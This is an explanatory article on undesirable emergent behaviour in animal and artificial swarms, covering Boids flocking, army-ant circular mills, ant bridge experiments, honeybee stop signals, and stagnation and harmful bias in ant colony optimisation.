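# Undesirable Emergent Behaviour in Swarm Intelligence: What Goes Wrong When Animal Swarming Is Copied into Artificial Agents

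## What is swarm intelligence, and when is its emergent behaviour undesirable?

Swarm intelligence is problem solving by many agents that act on local information without a central controller. An agent is anything that senses part of its surroundings and acts on what it senses, such as an ant, a robot or a small computer program. Agents in a swarm follow local rules, which are instructions each agent can carry out using only what it senses or receives nearby. An ant colony can settle on a short path to food this way, even though no ant compares the paths. Since the late 1980s, engineers have copied this approach in search software and groups of robots, and more recently in groups of programs built around large language models.

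Designers of swarm systems write rules for a single agent and rely on useful behaviour to emerge in the group. Sometimes the group does something the designers did not want, and this can happen even when every agent works as designed.

Blum and Gross (2015) credit the term "swarm intelligence" to the roboticist Gerardo Beni and co-workers. Beni and Jing Wang introduced it in 1989 to describe groups of simple robots that cooperate on a task without a shared clock and without much intelligence of their own. They called a robot system intelligent if it produced improbable order that nobody could foresee. The field also drew heavily on biology. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) traces its roots to research on self-organised behaviour in social insects, which later inspired methods for routing telephone and data traffic and for controlling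 groups of robots.

### Three rules and a flock

A flock of simulated birds is the easiest swarm to take apart. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate flocks on a computer without scripting the path of every bird, which is tedious and invites mistakes. In the resulting model, known as Boids, each simulated bird (a "boid") steers itself by three rules, in this order of priority:

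1. Collision avoidance: avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. Velocity matching: match the heading and speed of nearby flockmates.
3. Flock centring: stay close to nearby flockmates.

None of the three rules specifies the flock's size, shape or direction. Boids released near one another nevertheless gather, line up and turn together. Small flocks merge into larger ones, and a large flock splits to pass an obstacle. These are examples of emergent behaviour, which is a group-level pattern that no single agent's rules specify.

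Limiting these rules to nearby boids matters a great deal. A boid responds only to others within a sphere around it, and more weakly the farther away they are. At the edge of the flock, all its neighbours lie to one side, so the centring rule turns it firmly inwards. Deep inside, neighbours surround it evenly and the rule has almost no effect. In an earlier version, Reynolds had every boid steer towards the centre of the entire flock. This gave the boids more information but made the flocking worse, because a widely scattered flock converged on a single point all at once.

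The rules also counteract one another. Centring draws boids together when they drift apart, and avoidance separates them when they crowd, so their spacing eventually settles. This is negative feedback, a process that weakens a choice or pattern as it grows. Velocity matching can instead produce positive feedback, in which a choice becomes more likely because others have made it. When one boid turns, its neighbours copy the new heading, and their neighbours copy them. Couzin (2008) describes the same effect in animal groups, where aligning with near neighbours can spread a change of direction over long distances in a rapid wave of turning. The wave is valuable when a predator appears, but a false alarm can start the same wave because animals copy their neighbours' turns regardless of the cause.

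### Coordination through traces

Boids react to each other directly. Ants and termites also coordinate through traces they leave in their shared environment, which biologists call stigmergy. The trace is often a scent called a pheromone. Termites building a pillar drop soil pellets that carry a pheromone, which attracts other workers to add pellets at the same spot. If there are too few builders, the scent fades before the next worker arrives, so the pile stops attracting termites and no pillar forms. Above a critical density of builders, pillars appear. A modest change in the number of termites can therefore completely change what the colony does, even though each termite follows the same rules as before.

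Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* reduces most animal self-organisation to two "tricks" of this kind: stay near the group but not too near your neighbours, and mark things of interest with a pheromone. Fromm also describes how, when positive feedback is unchecked, small early accidents can grow into a lasting state, as when one video-cassette format or keyboard layout took over a whole market because everyone else was already using it. This is called lock-in when positive feedback holds a group to a poor choice although a better one is available. The best-known animal example is army ants that follow one another's trail in a circle until they die.

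Three kinds of artificial swarm use these ingredients. Optimisation algorithms search for a good answer when there are far too many possible answers to check, such as a short route through a hundred cities. In ant colony optimisation, the "ants" are pieces of software that build candidate routes, and the "pheromone" is a stored number that makes a choice more likely the next time. In particle swarm optimisation, each agent is a candidate answer that moves through the space of possible answers towards better ones that it and its neighbours have found. Robot swarms apply local rules in physical machines, which have short-range sensors and can collide or break down. The newest kind is groups of language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions and exchanges messages. Their rules are a written instruction together with whatever the model learned in training,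 so nobody can read them off as they could the three rules of Boids.

### What engineers gain and what they give up

Doing without a controller has several advantages. Each agent is simple, so it is easy to program and test. The swarm has no single point of failure and can carry on, perhaps less well, after losing some members. It adapts to changes in its surroundings without new instructions. The same rules work for ten agents or a thousand with little change. The agents act in parallel, and the group can operate when events move too fast for humans to supervise.

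The drawbacks come from the same source. An engineer learns little about how a thousand agents will behave by testing one thoroughly. It may be possible to predict whether agents will swarm at all, but the details are harder to predict, especially near the boundaries between types of group behaviour, such as the critical density of the termites. Engineers also cannot directly stop a group behaviour they dislike. They can only change a rule or a parameter for the individuals and see what follows. Reynolds met a mild form of this problem. When attraction and repulsion between boids grew in proportion to distance, the flock bounced as if on springs, although nothing in the formula specified bouncing. When they varied with the inverse square of distance, the flock moved much more like a real one.

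The remaining weakness is that a swarm may take too long to settle on an answer when a task has a deadline. Adding agents or making each one cleverer can shorten the search, but both also add computation, and finding the right balance is itself an optimisation problem.

### Unexpected, unwanted, broken or attacked

When a swarm misbehaves, people tend to confuse four things: behaviour nobody predicted, behaviour nobody wanted, a fault in a component, and an attack. To distinguish them, suppose thirty survey drones fly over a town using the Boids rules.

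On Monday the flock divides around a church tower and closes up again behind it. Nobody foresaw this, but it does no harm. On Tuesday the crew launch the drones from a space that is too small. They know that crowded boids burst outwards because each one is avoiding all the others at once, an effect Reynolds calls "flash expansion". The drones do this and scrape a fence. Nobody wanted that outcome, even though the crew predicted it, every part worked and no outsider interfered. On Wednesday one drone's motor fails. The drone lands as designed, its neighbours close the gap, and the survey finishes on time, so the group's response to the fault is both foreseen and harmless. On Thursday a prankster attacks the flock by flying a decoy into it. The crew had rehearsed this, and the drones steer round the decoy and carry on, with no fault or damage.

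In practice the four often occur together. A fault or an attack may set off a bad group response, in which case only the response is emergent. If one drone's motor fails and twenty healthy drones then circle the spot where it landed, the circling is emergent but the motor failure is not. Fromm blurs this distinction by classing unforeseeable failures and unexpected hardware and software faults as an undesirable form of emergence.

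Emergent behaviour is therefore undesirable when it defeats the system's purpose or causes harm, whether or not any part is broken. It need not be surprising, but whether it is undesirable depends on what the system is for. Flash expansion, for example, may look splendid in a film but would be dangerous in a warehouse.

Early Boids could also fail when each rule worked as intended. Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction, and the first version simply averaged these requests. If two pointed in roughly opposite directions, they cancelled out and the boid flew almost straight on, perhaps into an obstacle that either request alone would have avoided. Reynolds fixed this by limiting each boid's total acceleration and allocating it in order of priority, so that avoiding a wall could use all of it and briefly leave none for flock centring. This conflict occurs inside a single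 boid, so it is more a relative of group failure than an example of it. But in groups too, rules that are each sensible can combine to produce an action that none of them would produce alone.

### Does emergence have to be unpredictable?

Leaving surprise out of the definition is contested. In *Emergence as a Construct*, Goldstein makes unpredictability part of the concept, so a pattern counts as emergent only if nobody could predict it from, deduce it from or reduce it to its parts alone. Goldstein (2005) keeps this requirement under the heading "radically novel".

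In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim pressed an old objection that if "emergent" means "not derivable from current theory", the word only marks a gap in knowledge that better theory will close. This has happened at least once, when the quantum theory of chemical bonds explained the properties of chemical compounds, which early writers on emergence had used as their model case. Goldstein accepts this history and also grants that in simulations such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, a pattern is completely unpredictable only the first time anyone sees it. But Goldstein replies that complex systems obey nonlinear equations that mathematicians cannot solve exactly, so new differences keep appearing and prediction is never quite complete.

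Fromm sorts emergence into four types according to the feedback involved. A clock belongs to Type I because its parts have fixed roles and its behaviour is predictable. Swarms belong to Type II, "weak" emergence, where the members form a group that influences them in turn. Their behaviour is predictable in principle, though not in every detail. Type III covers systems with many feedback loops, which may be chaotic, and Type IV covers wholes that cannot be reduced to their parts even in principle. Following the philosopher Mark Bedau, Fromm uses "predictable in principle" to mean that the group pattern follows from the rules but can be derived only by running the simulation.

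Boids fits that description well. The model is deterministic apart from its random starting values, which the program can reproduce, so the same start always gives the same flight. Yet Reynolds complains of "unexpected annoyances" that turned up as deadlines approached. Goldstein's account fits someone who has only read the three rules, while Fromm's fits someone who has already watched the run. Much of the disagreement is about which of these two people should decide the matter.

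However, Fromm's classification should not reassure engineers too much. Fromm assigns systems that combine positive and negative feedback to Type III, which he lists as unpredictable or chaotic. A termite pillar has both kinds of feedback, since it grows by attraction while its scent fades. Engineers therefore need to establish predictability for each swarm, by simulation or by proof where one is possible.

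Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether behaviour is judged emergent depends on what the observer knows. They imagine six objects moving evenly round a circle. If the six are fixed to one rotating frame, there is only one object and no emergence. If they are separate but drift on the same current, the emergence is "nominal", because none of them reacts to any other. In the third case, each object has a sensor with a one-bit output and turns one way when another agent is in view and the other way when none is. Under suitable conditions this also produces a circle, and the emergence is weak, in Fromm's sense. Because the visible movement is identical in all three cases, two observers can watch the same system and disagree about whether anything emergent is going on, and more data on the movement will not resolve the disagreement.

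By the same reasoning, Vega and Nowzari propose that a swarm must have several similar agents that can each sense and act, interact locally, and produce a recognisable group behaviour without a leader. A flock of starlings meets these strict criteria, but a drone light show does not, because its drones do not choose their own movements. There is no consensus on the criteria. Many engineers would still call the light show a swarm, and some researchers allow swarms of dissimilar agents.

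Goldstein's requirement is awkward for the study of failures, because a harmful pattern would stop counting as emergent once an engineer managed to reproduce it in order to understand it. The group-level definition avoids this problem, but it needs a limit so that not every mishap involving many machines counts as emergent. The observer problem suggests what that limit should be.

A documented case of undesirable emergent behaviour needs known local rules, a measured group outcome and an identified mechanism. Without the rules, nobody can tell whether the agents are reacting to each other or being moved together by something else. Researchers need a measurement to say how badly the group did, and compared with what. The mechanism has to show step by step how the rules produced the outcome, because otherwise a hidden fault, an attack or bad luck might explain it equally well. The stories about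 Boids are good illustrations, but they do not meet this standard. Reynolds published the rules and explained why crowded boids fly apart, but did not measure how often the flock misbehaved or how serious the effects were.

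## How do animal swarms fail, and what keeps them working?

Natural selection only favours behaviour that leaves more offspring, on average, than the alternatives that happened to arise. A habit can meet that standard and still kill every animal that follows it in some rare situation, as one habit of army ants can. The millions of years that ants have followed scent trails therefore don't show that a robot following trails in the same way would be safe.

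### Army ants in a circle

A colony of the army ant *Eciton burchelli* may have half a million workers or more. *Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) describes raids in which up to 200,000 nearly blind foragers spread along trails of 100 metres or more. According to *The rise of army ants and their relatives*, army ants send out the whole swarm together to find food, while most other ants rely on individual scouts. A forager keeps its place in the swarm almost entirely by scent.

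Sometimes a group of these ants marches in a rotating ring, called a circular mill, until they die of exhaustion. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) analysed a mill in the open on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, and compared it with an earlier laboratory case and with the circling of fish schools. Mills tend to form when a moderate number of workers lose contact with their colony in a confined space. Experimenters can create these conditions in a laboratory, and exceptionally severe rain can create them in the forest.

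An ant senses scent at the tips of its two antennae and turns towards the stronger side. On a normal raid, this leads it to prey in one direction and to the nest in the other. When rain cuts a group off from the rest of the trail, the ants keep following the scent that they and their neighbours leave, and in a tight space their path soon forms a loop. Each lap adds more scent, so every ant has a fresh trail in front of it and comes across nothing that would make it stop.

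The ants must also come to march the same way round, and Couzin and Franks simulated how this happens. They put 50 simulated ants on a 50-centimetre stretch of trail and joined its ends, so that an ant walking off one end reappeared at the other. The ants started out facing both ways, and an ant that detected another ahead slowed down and turned aside. By chance, one direction soon had slightly more ants than the other. Ants going against the majority then had more head-on meetings, which made more of them turn round and enlarged the majority. Eventually all the ants moved in one direction, which differed at random from run to run. The scent was fixed in advance, so the model does not explain how the ring closes.

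This worked only when the ants' settings were moderate. Ants jammed if they turned aside too slowly, and their headings never lined up if they turned too quickly. Ants with a narrow field of detection missed others in front of them, while those with a very wide one wasted time dodging ants they would never have hit.

Couzin and Franks suggest that the agreement among ants in a mill reflects a colony's ability to choose a direction for a raid. If so, the mill is a useful group behaviour occurring in the wrong place. No ant is ill or injured at the start and each one follows its usual rules, so the mill is undesirable emergent behaviour in the strict sense. When an experimenter turns an ant round on a real raid trail, it soon resumes its old heading without help from other ants, so raiding ants seem to have a sense of direction. Observers have never seen stable two-way traffic in a mill, which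 suggests that whatever gives raiding ants this sense is absent there.

Mills do not always kill all their members. The American naturalist William Beebe found one in British Guiana that measured 365 metres round. It was six lines of ants wide in many places, and most of the ants were carrying eggs or larvae, according to Futility Closet's *Round and Round* (2015). According to an account quoted in TYWKIWDBI's *Now popularly referred to as a "death spiral"* (2010), each circuit took two and a half hours and the mill lasted two days, so an ant that survived throughout would have gone round about nineteen times and covered some seven kilometres. Many died before a few workers strayed off the trail and the column followed them into the forest. This contradicts the statement in *Round and Round* that nothing can break a mill once it has formed. Beebe's mill was also far larger than the small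 stranded groups in which mills usually form, so confinement cannot be the whole explanation.

The ants that saved the column did so by making an error in following scent. Couzin and Franks note that army ants rarely make such errors, probably because an ant that loses the swarm has little else to guide it. In other species, errors may be useful because ants that wander off a trail can discover new food. Following scent accurately keeps an army ant raid together, but it also makes it hard for the ants to leave a mill.

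Selection has had plenty of time to remove this weakness. Fossil and genetic evidence places the origin of army ants in the mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, and no known species has lost any part of the army-ant way of life. (It is less certain that they all descend from one army-ant ancestor, because the relationships among the main branches of the wider group are largely unresolved.) The weakness probably survives because mills are rare and a colony usually loses only a small part of its workforce to them, whereas following the trail closely helps the colony every day.

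### A bridge with two branches

Ants can also agree on a poor choice when nothing has cut them off. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments by the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and colleagues, in which Argentine ants had to cross a bridge with two branches between their nest and food. *Ant Colony Optimization* (Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle, 2006) describes the simplest version, where both branches were the same length. The ants left pheromone as they walked and tended to follow the stronger scent. At first they chose at random, but soon one branch had a little more scent by chance. It attracted more ants, which left more scent, until the whole colony used it. When the experimenters repeated the test, the colony settled on each branch about half the time.

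No harm comes of this when the branches are equal. But the colony's unanimity plainly carries no information about which branch is better.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) made one branch longer than the other. Ants that happened to take the short branch both ways returned to the nest first, so the short branch had fresh scent at both ends before the long one did, and later ants followed it. An early return thus served as a sign of a short path. *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour* (Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz, 2000) reports that the colony chose the short branch in most of the 14 runs with one branch twice as long as the other.

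The experimenters also had a formula for the choice. If m₁ ants have used the first branch so far and m₂ the second, the next ant takes the first with probability

p₁ = (m₁ + k)ʰ / [(m₁ + k)ʰ + (m₂ + k)ʰ]

The constant k controls how much traffic it takes before the ants develop a clear preference, and h controls how sharply they favour the busier branch. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for h fit the experiments well. After two ants have taken the first branch and none the second, the next ant has only a 55 per cent chance of taking the first. After 100 ants on the first and 50 on the second, the chance is 75 per cent. That is more than the first branch's two-thirds share of past traffic, so its lead tends to grow until nearly all the ants use it.

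Length isn't in the formula and matters only through the timing of the first returns, so the method depends on both branches being open from the start. In another 18 runs, the experimenters opened the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, and the colony kept using the long branch. According to the formula, if 200 ants have crossed the long branch and none the short one, fewer than one ant in a hundred will try the short one next. The scent on the long branch fades, but in Argentine ants it lasts too long for the colony to switch. This is lock-in, and it can happen even when both branches open together, if by chance the ants mark the long one first.

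Real ants are more varied than this experiment suggests. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant*, found that the common garden ant, *Lasius niger*, also picks the shorter of two paths, but that U-turns contribute much more to the choice than laying scent in both directions. Many ants turn back partway, and how often they do so depends on the path's length and shape and the strength of its trail. Sakiyama and Wada (2025), in *Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants*, report that Argentine ants themselves can adjust their trail networks when high-quality food moves. The bridge experiment tested one mechanism under narrow conditions, with a permanent supply of food at the far end, so it doesn't establish that wild colonies are usually stuck.

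### Crowding keeps ants flexible

The abundant food in such experiments affects the results. In an earlier test, colonies of *Lasius niger* that had started on a poor feeder could not switch to a better one that appeared later. Yet in the field, ants seem to spread out across food sources according to what each offers. In *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (2012), Grüter, Schürch and colleagues tested whether crowding could explain the difference.

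Experimenters gave six ant colonies a T-shaped track with a syrup feeder at the end of each arm. The ants drank through holes that each had room for at most eight ants, and the experimenters varied the number of holes. With one hole per feeder, the colony divided almost equally between two identical feeders. With 9 or 27 holes, most of the ants went to one feeder. In 11 of 12 trials, the feeder that was ahead after five minutes stayed ahead for the whole two hours.

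In a second experiment, the better feeder, with three times as many holes, appeared 15 minutes after the first. This time, crowding at the first feeder allowed the colonies to quickly move most of their foragers to the better one. A simulation with 500 artificial ants gave the same result and showed that the trail did not have to fade for this to happen. In *Lasius niger*, only ants that have fed mark the trail. Once a feeder is full of ants, newcomers cannot drink, so they add no scent. In the simulation, they then wander off at random, and some find the other feeder.

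Crowding is a form of negative feedback that comes from the size of the feeder, not from any rule the ants follow. If an engineer copies the ants' rules faithfully but gives the agents an unlimited food source, or software routes that any number of them can use, the system will lack the crowding that kept the colony flexible.

### The honeybee's stop signal

Honeybees also have a brake. When a colony divides, a swarm leaves with a queen and waits in the open while scouts search for a nest site. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which sends other bees to inspect the cavity. Some of these bees return and dance for it too. If scouts find two good sites, two groups of dancers compete for recruits. Failing to agree is dangerous because the swarm may split and lose its queen (commentary from *Science*, reproduced by Life Inspired, 2012).

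Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts from one site give stop signals to bees dancing for the other. The scout follows the dancer for about three circuits of her dance, lunges at her, nearly always head first, and gives two or three buzzes of about a fifth of a second each. A single signal seldom ends a dance. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* reports that in foraging colonies, where bees use the same signal, it makes the dancer pause and somewhat lowers the chance that she will continue. It therefore takes many signals to stop the dancing for a site, so one mistaken bee can do little damage.

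"Cross inhibition" means that each group suppresses the other but not its own members, which widens the larger group's lead. Suppose 60 bees are dancing for site A and 40 for site B. Each A dancer has 40 opponents and each B dancer has 60, so dancers for B receive signals more often. If A loses 10 per cent of its dancers over some period, B loses 15 per cent, which leaves 54 against 34. A's lead, which was 1.5 to 1, is now almost 1.6 to 1 and keeps growing. If bees instead butted any dancer they met, every dancer would have the same number of potential attackers, and both sides would lose the same share. A 10 per cent loss would then leave 54 against 36, and the lead would still be 1.5 to 1.

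A model of the swarm behaved in the same way. According to Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind*, the simulated bees reached deadlock between two sites when they had no stop signals or used them indiscriminately. Only selective signals produced agreement, and they did so rapidly. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* uses a mean-field model, which tracks the fraction of bees in each state instead of each bee, to compare four ways in which foraging bees might discourage one another. The choice among them can strongly affect how well the colony adapts when the quality of its feeders changes. An engineer who adds negative feedback to an artificial swarm therefore needs to specify what kind.

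Foraging bees also use stop signals to warn of trouble at a food site. A bee that meets an attacker or worsening conditions there returns and signals to bees dancing for that site. *Honey Bee Inhibitory Signaling Is Tuned to Threat Severity* reports that Asian honeybees vary these signals with the predator. Among dances for natural food sources that received stop signals, 42 per cent ended with a signal in the last fifth of the dance. If the signals had no effect, they would have been spread evenly through the dance, with about 20 per cent in that part. The ants in a mill have no comparable way to learn that their route has gone bad.

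Cross inhibition breaks deadlocks, but it does not prevent a swarm from choosing a worse site. It favours whichever group is larger, even if that group is larger because its site was found first. The swarm still depends on scouts that inspect sites for themselves and report honestly on what they find. Groups of robots that vote between options also depend on independent inspection and honest reporting.

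### Conditions that may not transfer

Copying the rules that animals follow does not reproduce the conditions under which their swarms work. Four of these conditions matter most to anyone copying a swarm, and artificial systems can lack any or all of them.

Long selection in one kind of environment adjusts the settings of an animal's rules as well as the rules themselves. Couzin and Franks filmed army ants in Panama and measured their speeds, turning and reactions. The ants' settings fell within the range where, in the model, traffic lanes form and flow is greatest. A colony must finish its raid between dawn and dusk, so slow traffic harms the colony, and selection has presumably acted on it for a very long time. A robot designer who copies the rules still has to find the right settings by trial. Settings also don't carry over from one environment to another. The army ants' settings fail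 in severe rain because it is so unusual, and a company can change its robots' environment in an afternoon by moving them from a warehouse to a street.

Shared genetic interest makes signals trustworthy. Workers in an ant or honeybee colony rarely breed. They pass on their genes mainly by helping the queen's offspring, so a forager has little to gain from laying a false trail. In Science News' *Ant Traffic Flow*, Couzin contrasts ants with human drivers: "Ants are not selfish." If delivery robots from rival firms shared a pavement, each firm could gain by making its own robots push ahead or exaggerate how urgent their loads were, and the other firms' robots would have to check every message or ignore them all. A single owner can avoid much of this by giving every robot the same goal. But a common interest protects only against deceit, so it doesn't prevent failures such as ant mills, where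 all the ants already share the same interest.

A colony can also survive losing workers. A mill that kills a thousand ants in a colony of half a million removes 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Other ants can wander off and die without endangering the colony, as long as a few find food. When biologists call an ant colony robust, they mean that the colony survives even if some of its members die. This standard suits a search program, which loses only computing time when it discards a million bad routes. It suits a swarm of thirty survey drones much less well, because each drone is expensive and could fall on someone. The same mechanism can therefore be acceptable in software and unacceptable in machines, even if it fails equally often in both.

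Finally, animals move slowly and sense only what is close to them. The army ants in the Panama study ran at about 13 centimetres a second and reacted to one another at a distance of about 1.2 centimetres, or one and a half body lengths. A honeybee makes contact with only a few others at a time. A mistake therefore spreads slowly through the group, which gives other animals time to find something better. *Collective decision-making in microbes* describes how strong positive feedback can quickly build support for the first option found, which may not be the best, before the group discovers the others. Programs can copy a choice to thousands of agents in a fraction of a second. In Reynolds's simulation, boids with no limit on range knew the centre of the entire flock, and they all rushed towards it.

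Limits on speed and sensing range slow some processes in a swarm. A designer who removes these limits has to find out what they were slowing down, and may need to replace them with something else. Artificial agents need not be as slow and short-sighted as ants, however. Short range is part of the reason an ant cannot tell that it is walking in a circle, while one overhead camera would immediately reveal a group of robots circling.

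### Copying a simpler animal

Engineers usually copy a model of an animal rather than the whole animal, and the model may leave out something that mattered. In the Boids model, for example, each bird responds to all flockmates within a fixed distance. Ballerini and colleagues reported in 2008 that real starlings instead appear to track their six or seven nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

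The two rules give much the same result only while the spacing in the flock stays the same. Suppose a bird follows every neighbour within a fixed distance, and that distance takes in seven. If the flock spreads out until the birds are twice as far apart, the same volume of air holds only an eighth as many, so on average the bird has less than one neighbour to follow and may drift away. If the flock tightens to half the original spacing, the bird has 56 to follow. A bird that follows its nearest seven has seven in every case. This would help a flock stay together when a falcon scatters it, which is when an artificial flock built on fixed distance is most likely to break up.

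Reynolds designed Boids to produce convincing animation, so this difference does not make it a bad model. It is unclear whether other flocking animals follow the starlings' rule. A robot cannot always follow it, because a radio or camera with a range of ten metres cannot detect the seventh-nearest robot if it is twelve metres away. But real starlings are poor evidence that a fixed-distance flock will hold together, because they apparently use a different rule.

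Ant models are similarly simplified. The bridge formula leaves out U-turns, crowding at the food and the ants' sense of direction, although experiments have found each of these in one species or another. A simple model is easier to understand and program, and for many purposes it is good enough. But evidence that an animal copes well with a changing world does not automatically apply to a simplified model of it.

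### Biology has supplied designs that work

A defender of biological inspiration can reply that this is too pessimistic, because the designs work. Ants inspired a family of search algorithms that Bonabeau and colleagues ranked in 2000 as the best available for some scheduling and layout problems, and one was already routing petrol trucks in Italian-speaking Switzerland. Convergence offers a more interesting argument. University of Bristol's *House-hunting honey bees shed light on how human brains come to a decision* describes how groups of neurons appear to suppress one another much as rival groups of bees do. If two systems this different arrived at the same arrangement, it probably solves a general problem and is not just a quirk of bees.

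This is a good reason to look to animals for ideas. Animal swarms show that groups can make good decisions without a controller, and studying them saves engineers from searching through all possible local rules, most of which would produce nothing useful.

However, the ant algorithms succeeded partly because their designers did not copy the ants exactly. According to Bonabeau and colleagues, computer scientists had to make the artificial pheromone evaporate faster than is biologically plausible to avoid the lock-in seen on the bridge. They also let the artificial ants take account of distances, which the bridge ants never measured. Even so, the simplest version did poorly on large problems. The petrol trucks are evidence that the modified algorithm works on the kind of problem its users tested, but they provide little evidence of how an unmodified copy would behave or how the modified one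 would handle an untried task. Published successes are also a biased sample, since engineers have less reason to write up the animal-inspired designs they abandoned.

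## Why can an ant-based algorithm get worse the longer it runs?

In ant colony optimisation, solutions usually improve from round to round as pheromone builds up on the pieces that the simulated ants use. On some problems, solutions get worse because certain pieces collect more pheromone simply by fitting into more solutions. This can happen even when every ant follows its rules correctly, so it is undesirable emergent behaviour.

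### Building a tour from pieces

The standard test is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities once. Ant System, the first ant-based algorithm, was tested on it in the early 1990s. It stores a pheromone value for each link between two cities because there are too many possible tours to store a value for each one. With 20 cities, there are 190 links but about 60 million billion possible tours.

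In each round, several ants build one tour each. An ant starts in a random city, keeps moving to cities it has not yet visited until none is left, and then closes the loop. Dorigo and colleagues give the rule for each move. An ant in city i goes to city j with probability

pᵢⱼ = (τᵢⱼ)ᵅ (ηᵢⱼ)ᵝ / Σₗ (τᵢₗ)ᵅ (ηᵢₗ)ᵝ

Here τᵢⱼ is the pheromone on the link, ηᵢⱼ is 1 divided by the link's length, and the sum covers all the cities the ant still has to visit. The exponents α and β control how strongly pheromone and distance affect the choice. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and the ant can go to a city 2 kilometres away or one 4 kilometres away. With equal pheromone on both links, it chooses the nearer city 80 per cent of the time. If the longer link has four times as much pheromone, it chooses each city half the time.

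When all the ants have finished, the program updates every link:

τᵢⱼ ← (1 − ρ) τᵢⱼ + Σₖ Δτᵢⱼ(k)

The evaporation rate ρ is the share of pheromone that disappears each round. The deposit from ant k, Δτᵢⱼ(k), equals Q/Lₖ if that ant used the link and zero otherwise, where Q is a constant and Lₖ is the length of the ant's tour. An ant with a 100-kilometre tour therefore adds twice as much to each of its links as an ant with a 200-kilometre tour. A link that no ant uses loses the same fraction of its pheromone every round and soon has almost none.

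Artificial ants can do several things that real ants cannot. They take distances into account, and they remember their route, so they can retrace and mark it once it is complete (Stützle and Hoos, 2000, *MAX–MIN Ant System*). Most importantly, they score each finished solution and deposit pheromone according to the score. Route length matters only because the programmer put it into the formulas, since artificial ants all finish a round together and a short route does not give them the head start it gave real ants on the bridge.

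Many versions also have a routine, called a daemon, that compares all the ants' solutions and may, for example, put extra pheromone on the best one so far. A daemon is a small central controller, so these versions count as swarm intelligence only in a loose sense.

### Lock-in on two branches

Christian Blum's 2005 tutorial *Ant Colony Optimization* reduces the method to two branches between a nest and food, as in the bridge experiments. The branches have lengths 3 and 5. Each ant deposits an amount of pheromone equal to 1 divided by the length of the branch it took, which is 0.33 for the short branch and 0.2 for the long one. The chance that an ant chooses a branch is that branch's share of the total pheromone.

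Suppose both branches start with a pheromone value of 0.1, half the pheromone evaporates each round, and one ant walks per round. The first ant chooses at random. If it takes the long branch, evaporation reduces both values to 0.05 and the ant adds 0.2 to the long branch, which then has 0.25 of the total 0.30. The next ant therefore takes the long branch with probability 0.83. The table shows what happens if later ants also take the long branch.

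| Ants so far, all on the long branch | Pheromone on short branch | Pheromone on long branch | Chance that the next ant takes the long branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.325 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.3625 | 0.97 |

An ant on the short branch would leave more pheromone, but this makes no difference until an ant takes that branch. Continuing the last column indefinitely and multiplying all its probabilities together gives about 0.36, so in more than a third of runs no ant ever tries the short branch.

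More ants per round help a great deal. Blum's review article *Ant colony optimization* (2005) reports 100 simulated runs for each of two colony sizes, 10 and 100 ants, with branches of lengths 1 and 2. Both colonies came to use the short branch, but the smaller one fluctuated more. If 100 ants divide evenly in the first round, the short branch receives twice as much pheromone as the long one, and about two-thirds of the ants take it in the next round.

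In larger problems, lock-in can take the form of stagnation, in which all the ants keep building the same solution. Stützle and Hoos describe how an attempt to speed up the search can cause this. An "elitist" version of Ant System gives extra pheromone to the best tour found so far. A moderate amount seems to help, but too much makes the ants settle early on a mediocre tour.

### When the average solution gets worse

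On the bridge, each branch is a complete solution, so its pheromone reflects the quality of that solution alone. In a harder problem, each piece of a solution also belongs to many others and gains pheromone from all of them. According to Blum's tutorial, this approach relies on two assumptions: good solutions consist of good pieces, and good pieces gain more pheromone on average than others. The tutorial includes a small example in which the second assumption fails.

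Five points in a row are joined by four links, A, B, C and D, with weights of 1, 2, 2 and 1 in that order. The task is to choose two adjoining links with the lowest total weight. The only possible pairs are AB, with a total of 3, BC, with 4, and CD, with 3. An ant picks any link first and then adds one that touches it.

At the start, all four links have equal pheromone, so an ant is equally likely to choose any of them first. If it starts with A, it has to add B, and if it starts with D, it has to add C. If it starts with B, it adds A or C with equal probability, and if it starts with C, it adds B or D with equal probability. So ants build AB three-eighths of the time, CD three-eighths, and the poor answer BC a quarter.

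Each ant then deposits pheromone on both links in its answer, and each link receives 1 divided by the answer's cost. Link A gains only from AB, so its average gain per ant is 3/8 × 1/3, or 0.125. Link B gains the same amount from AB and another 1/4 × 1/4 from BC, for a total of 0.1875. By symmetry, D gains as much as A, and C as much as B. The two middle links gain 50% more than the outer ones, although they cost twice as much. In the next round, the ants are more likely to choose the middle links, so they build BC more often.

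Let q be the pheromone on B divided by the total on A and B. If the two ends of the row stay equal, the chance of building BC is q². If every round's deposits also match their averages, q climbs from 0.5 to about 0.73, and the chance of building BC rises from 25 to 54 per cent. The average objective value, where lower is better, rises from 3.25 to 3.54, so ants that ignored the pheromone would do better.

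The decline in this example may not last. If one end of the row gains slightly more pheromone than the other by chance, the difference tends to grow and can eventually lead the ants to AB or CD. Small colonies have larger random fluctuations, so they can escape the decline sooner. Blum's tutorial tracks the average quality of solutions on this row over 2,000 rounds, with 10 ants and with 1,000. It also covers a larger case, in which 10 ants look for connected sets of 30 links in a network with 65 points and 125 links. Blum uses these runs to illustrate harmful bias, which shows up as a fall in performance over time.

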